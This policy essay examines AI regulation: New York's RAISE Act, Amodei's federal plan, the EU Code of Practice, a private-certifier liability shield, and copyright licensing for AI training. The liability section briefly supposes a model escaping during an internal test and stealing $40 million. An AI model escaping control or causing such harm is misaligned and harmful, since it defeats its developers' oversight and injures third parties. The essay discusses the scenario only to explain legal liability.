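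The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. Fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law is still tougher in some respects. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) states that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state by 1 January 2027. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027.

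Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan for federal legislation would go much further than either state has. The table compares it with earlier rules.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 and RAISE | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Publish a framework | Publish a framework and follow it | Mandatory assessments |
| Outside checks | None | None required | Outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs |
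| Stopping a dangerous model | The company's own promise | Only if the company's framework requires it | Government power to block risky training |

Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan would legally require some of the restraint that Anthropic had stopped promising to exercise alone. This fits the company's argument that a pause makes sense only if its rivals pause too, since a statute would also bind them.

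New York may be the first to require the audits that California dropped in 2025. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal that would require audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing power they use. If New York does require audits, legislators will have built the law on the voluntary frameworks and added outside checks later.

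### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union instead left the details of the AI Act's broad duties to a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, organised the drafting. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive drafts. Companies therefore influenced the text without having the final say, although campaigners complained that model developers had privileged access.

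The Commission published the final Code, which has three chapters, in July 2025. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise to obey robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls when they collect data, and to give rights holders a way to complain. Obeying robots.txt, which an American judge compared to a "keep off the grass" sign, thus became part of a company's evidence that it complies with European law.

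The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must have a framework, as under the Seoul commitments, but they must also decide in advance which risks they would find unacceptable, generally have outsiders evaluate their models, and send the AI Office a report before release.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show how it does so by other means, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Signing does not guarantee that a company has complied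 with the law.

The enforcement powers behind the Code are much greater than California's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion of turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model, so nobody can yet tell whether signatories receive gentler treatment than Meta.

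In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Code requires extensive measures against malicious misuse, while the Act itself contains relatively little on the subject. They worry that leaving so much to companies' discretion could weaken the rules, and that governments lack the money and expertise to check the results. They also think the Act assumes that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release.

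Anthropic's vending machine trials show why that assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Claude lost money in the first trial, but a later version ran the business much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. A report written before release could easily have missed this difference in performance. The Commission can update a code faster than legislators can amend the Act, but companies will have to decide whether to sign the new version.

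### A liability shield for certified developers

The Code offers companies an easier relationship with a regulator, while *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving them protection from some lawsuits. A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and submit to an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

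If a criminal used a certified model to steal $40 million from a bank, the bank could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection would not cover the developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped during an internal test and committed the same theft, the bank could sue the developer.

Ball thinks lawsuits are a bad way to police misuse of a technology with so many applications. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company for carrying the fraudster's call, and Ball thinks AI developers should have similar protection. Otherwise, he argues, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first safety standards case by case, after accidents. Litigation is also wasteful. By the estimates he cites, victims receive about half of the money awarded in such cases, compared with 85 per cent under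 the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

Competition between certifiers could reward the most lenient one. To counter this, Ball proposes that if a negligent certifier loses its licence, every developer it certified also loses its liability shield, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company would then avoid a certifier known to be lax. But if one certifier covered most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

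The bank in the example also loses its best chance of recovering the money, because the thief has probably spent it. Few individual criminals could pay for even a small part of a very large harm. The developer would have less reason to prevent misuse beyond what its certifier requires, and insurers would have less reason to inspect it. Ball's alternatives include ending the shield when property damage exceeds $500 million, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care while letting victims prove otherwise. The presumption would keep more of ordinary negligence law, but he accepts that fewer developers might then join.

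Ball also acknowledges that certifiers would need staff from the companies they supervise, and that some of these people might still own shares in those companies. He suggests making them sell the shares or limiting how many such people a certifier may employ. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but a certifier that depends on developers' fees would still have a reason to please its clients.

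Legislators have shown little enthusiasm for the bargain. California's SB 813, which proposed a similar system of licensed private bodies, stalled in a state senate committee in 2025, the year SB 53 passed. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act would have protected developers from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors if the developers published technical information. It does not appear to have become law. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would also use licensed private auditors but would make the audits compulsory, so it would not need a liability shield to attract developers.

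### When a statute sets the price

A legislature can also take the central decision away from the parties. In December 2025 a committee of India's industry department proposed a mandatory licence for AI training under the slogan "One Nation, One License, One Payment". Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of the revenue from their AI systems to a single non-profit body, which would pass the money to rights holders through their societies. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and preferred an exception that would let developers train without paying unless owners opted out.

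The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it does, collecting societies would still distribute money but could no longer set a price or withhold permission. Merges recommended almost the opposite. A small developer would no longer have to find thousands of owners, but everyone would depend on a committee to choose a sensible rate and change it when the market changed.

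On 10 November, Open Future proposed a levy on developers' EU revenue that would apply regardless of where a company had trained its model. Owners would give up the power to reserve their works in exchange for a right to payment that they could not sign away. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would support libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

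Open Future does not set the rate or the exact shares. At an assumed rate of 3 per cent, a developer with €1 billion of EU revenue would pay €30 million. If 70 per cent went to creators and rights holders, they would receive €21 million and the institutions would receive €9 million. GEMA wants 30 per cent of a music generator's income for compositions alone. A levy at this level would therefore give songwriters much less from each service that would have paid GEMA's tariff, but it would also collect from services that have refused.

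Many private deals would survive because the scheme would not cover paywalled content or the use of articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. A newspaper could therefore keep selling access to its archive and daily news. An illustrator whose pictures are on an open website would have no individual deal to negotiate, though most illustrators have little chance of getting one now.

Open Future submitted the proposal to the European Commission's review of copyright. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for developers to get protected content. Open Future thinks these aims conflict as long as each owner and developer must make a separate deal. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, Biga (2026) also sees an unavoidable trade-off but favours keeping the opt-out system, with standard machine-readable reservations. He points out that even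 where training is free, copyright still applies to what a model produces. The Commission does not appear to have proposed legislation yet.

A Belgian case could affect the design of any European payment scheme. Belgium gave authors and performers a right to payment from streaming and content-sharing services, which they keep even after transferring their other rights to a producer. Only collecting societies can claim the money. Companies including Google, Spotify and Sony Music challenged the law. On 19 November Advocate General Szpunar advised that EU law allows such an arrangement in principle, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). But he thought that rights holders must still be able to let others use their work for free, and that some of Belgium's detailed rules unlawfully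 restricted the freedom to provide services.

If the judges agree, a compulsory payment for AI training may need an exception for authors who want to let anyone use their work for free. The EU could amend its copyright directives to avoid part of the problem, but it would still have to comply with the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### How a licence can make free copying unlawful

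James Gibson's *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) explains how companies can change the law without lobbying for it. Suppose a film-maker wants to use a short clip and has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fair-use case. Losing would cost $150,000, so a 20 per cent chance of losing makes the expected loss $30,000. A licence costs $5,000, so the film-maker buys one even though the clip was probably free to use, and the next film-maker does the same.

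These purchases matter because judges in fair-use cases consider how a use affects the market for the work. Once many people pay for clips, an owner can argue that each unpaid use costs it a licence fee. The next film-maker's chance of winning may fall from 80 to 60 per cent, which gives film-makers more reason to buy a licence. Licences that film-makers first bought out of caution can become legally required, even though no judge or legislator decided that they should be.

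Two photocopying cases fit this account well. In 1973 a federal court held that government medical libraries could copy journal articles for researchers without paying. The Copyright Clearance Center opened a few years later and sold permission to copy. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court ruled against Texaco, an oil company whose scientist had copied articles for his files, partly because the company could have bought a licence. The court counted the lost fees as harm, and tried to avoid circular reasoning by considering only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Licensing does not explain the whole difference between the two rulings, because Congress had passed a new copyright statute in the meantime and Texaco was a business.

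AI training looks like an ideal setting for the same process, but two federal judges in San Francisco did not accept the argument that a market for licences weighs against fair use. They ruled within two days of each other in June 2025, when developers had already signed dozens of licences, many while insisting that they did not need permission.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, according to a case summary by the law firm BakerHostetler. He accepted that a market for training licences might develop but held that copyright did not entitle authors to control it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also rejected the argument about lost licence fees. He considered it circular, because any copyright owner could claim to have lost the fee for the use in dispute.

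Chhabria was more worried that a model trained on novels could flood the market with competing novels and reduce human authors' sales. He suggested this would often make unlicensed training unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Under his approach, authors would do better to show that AI-generated books reduce their sales than to produce a long list of licences.

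In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, a judge in Delaware counted the effect on a potential market for training data. Ross had used headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a legal research tool. Kochetkov contrasts this ruling with *Bartz* and notes that the systems and the origin of the data differed. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw, whereas Claude is not a substitute for any particular novel. Licences may matter more when the new product does much the same job as the original, as Texaco's photocopies did.

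The US Copyright Office came closer to Gibson's account in a May 2025 report. It concluded that training is not automatically fair use, and that unlicensed training is harder to defend where developers can obtain suitable licences. If appeals courts adopt that view, every new deal will help authors who sue a developer without a licence. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells AI licences, would then earn money from each sale and also strengthen the legal case for buying more.

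The *Bartz* settlement ended any chance of an appeal against Alsup's ruling on training, but Ross took its case to the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, which heard argument in December 2025. Other courts will have many chances to rule on fair use, which is raised in most of the more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies that Kupferschmid (2026) counts in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. Kupferschmid runs the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. So far, American judges have not let AI licences settle the fair use question, but only a few have considered it.

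### What *Like Company* could add

European law gives licences a different role, because the EU legislature has already decided when developers may copy works without paying. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing income, but he still considered training to be generally covered by the text-and-data-mining exception. An owner can reserve its works from the exception and then sell permission to use them, so licensing can develop alongside it.

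Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on chatbots' use of news. One of the disputed articles was about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton in Hungary. Google's Gemini is allowed to tell its users about the plan, because nobody owns the fact. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it may infringe the publisher's right if Google reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or if the answer reproduces the article's wording so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original.

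Google would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business or if it had not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) adds that the right to make articles available to the public would be infringed only if their wording was recognisable in answers systematically, not just occasionally.

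A developer could respond by buying a licence or by making its summaries less like the originals, just as developers can filter song lyrics instead of paying GEMA. The opinion would most help publishers whose articles are behind a paywall or whose readers value the writing as well as the facts. It would do little for a website that mainly reports sports results.

Szpunar thinks the result would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about current events. Schrepel (2026) disagrees in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visitors from search, while Google can usually find the same news elsewhere. Schrepel found that 34 points in the opinion make claims about the market, 18 of them without a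 source. The opinion also cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined relations between Google and publishers since 2020.

Schrepel's objection is persuasive when a small publisher is dealing with Google, but weaker when the publisher is a newspaper with exclusive reporting or the chatbot company has no search engine. It also suggests that a copyright ruling alone would not produce fair deals. The Commission opened a competition investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the opinion. A rule letting publishers refuse the chatbot without leaving Google's search results might help them more than a stronger property right.

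In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, the society, a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash judgment could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without resolving whether creators consent or how they share the income. The court has two more generative AI cases from Hungary pending, so it need not settle everything in this one.

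### When a promise prevents a statute

A voluntary measure can also be good enough to stop people from demanding a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to do voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for legislation.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the campaign leaves the public 70 better off. If they adopt voluntary measures worth 50, the law would add another 50, so it is still worth fighting for. But if the measures are worth 71, the law would add only 29, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public gives up.

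The public ends up with 71 instead of the 70 it would have had after paying for the campaign. The companies also gain if the agreed measures cost them less than the law would have. In the model, an agreement that prevents a law can therefore leave both sides better off, even though the public gets protection worth 29 less than the law would have provided.

Companies can offer much less if the campaign might fail. Suppose the law is worth 100 to campaigners, and a campaign costs 30 and has an even chance of success. Voluntary measures worth 41 are then enough to deter a campaign, because the law would add only 59, and half of that is 29.5, less than the campaign's cost. Lobbying can reduce what companies need to offer even further by making the law harder to win. In 2025, technology investors and executives launched a political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour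 strict AI rules.

The comparison also assumes the companies keep doing what they promised. Suppose they cut their measures from 71 to 45 after public attention has moved on, when a new campaign for a law would be worthwhile only if the law added at least 60. A law would now add 55, so the public is left with 45. The public would have done better to insist on the law at the start.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested part of the theory with data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of legislation in each American state, since an organised public can campaign more easily. Companies reduced their toxic releases more where membership was higher. This supports the idea that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it does not show that the reductions prevented legislation. States with many conservationists may also have had stricter inspectors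 or more demanding customers.

Online advertising is a less reassuring example. In 2000, while the Federal Trade Commission was calling for privacy legislation, several advertising companies adopted a common privacy code. The commission stopped asking for a general law the following year, and Congress did not pass one. Within about three years, only two members remained in the group behind the code. Some members left because of the collapse of many internet companies, and the commission retreated partly because its leadership changed, so the code may have had little effect on Congress. But no renewed threat of legislation was strong enough to bring back the companies that left.

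Safety promises have not prevented AI laws in California, New York or Europe, where legislators acted after the leading developers had published frameworks. It is less clear whether the promises have delayed federal law in the United States. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute since companies made the White House commitments in 2023, but it had not passed one before then either, and party divisions and fear of falling behind China could be enough to explain the delay.

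### Which outcome is likeliest?

Legislators are most likely to copy a private rule when the leading companies already follow it and compliance costs little. Frontier safety frameworks meet both conditions, so more American states will probably require them. More expensive measures, such as audits and a power to stop training, will probably become law only after a serious accident or with support from developers that want to bind their rivals. RAISE Act 2.0 is a good test of this prediction. If New York passes it with the audits and computing limits intact, and without an accident prompting it, private frameworks will have been a better foundation for strict law than they now appear.

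Researchers could also check whether companies promise less once their promises are legally enforceable. They could count the specific commitments in each framework, such as a numerical threshold or a definite duty to stop, before and after SB 53 took effect. If the count fell more among developers above the $500 million cutoff than among those just below it, that would suggest the statute had weakened the promises. Because there are so few companies, researchers would also need to read each company's explanation for every change.

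It takes a capable regulator to give a private text legal effect, so this outcome is more likely in the EU than in Washington. The Commission's first cases will show whether signing the Code benefits a company. If Meta, which did not sign, and a signatory receive similar fines for similar breaches, other companies will have little reason to sign the next version.

For training data, a statutory payment becomes more attractive the longer voluntary licences leave out most authors and small developers. The Commission could ask collecting societies how much AI income they received in 2026 and how many works it covered. If the societies have signed several large developers by the time the Commission decides on reform, the case for replacing their tariffs will be much weaker. If they still have only a few small customers, a levy may be the only way most authors will be paid.

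Private licences are most likely to change copyright law in the United States, where judges consider the market when they decide fair use. The clearest evidence would be an appeals court citing the growth of AI licensing as a reason to reject fair use for a general-purpose model, as the *Texaco* court cited licensing when it rejected fair use for photocopying.

A promise is most likely to prevent a statute when campaigning is expensive and the public can see some improvement. The September 2026 White House accord nearly meets these conditions, because Trump opposes binding rules and the companies will soon have new auditors and board committees to point to. If sponsors in Congress drop their bills and cite the accord as the reason, it will have helped prevent a law. The public would then need to watch whether the companies keep their auditors.
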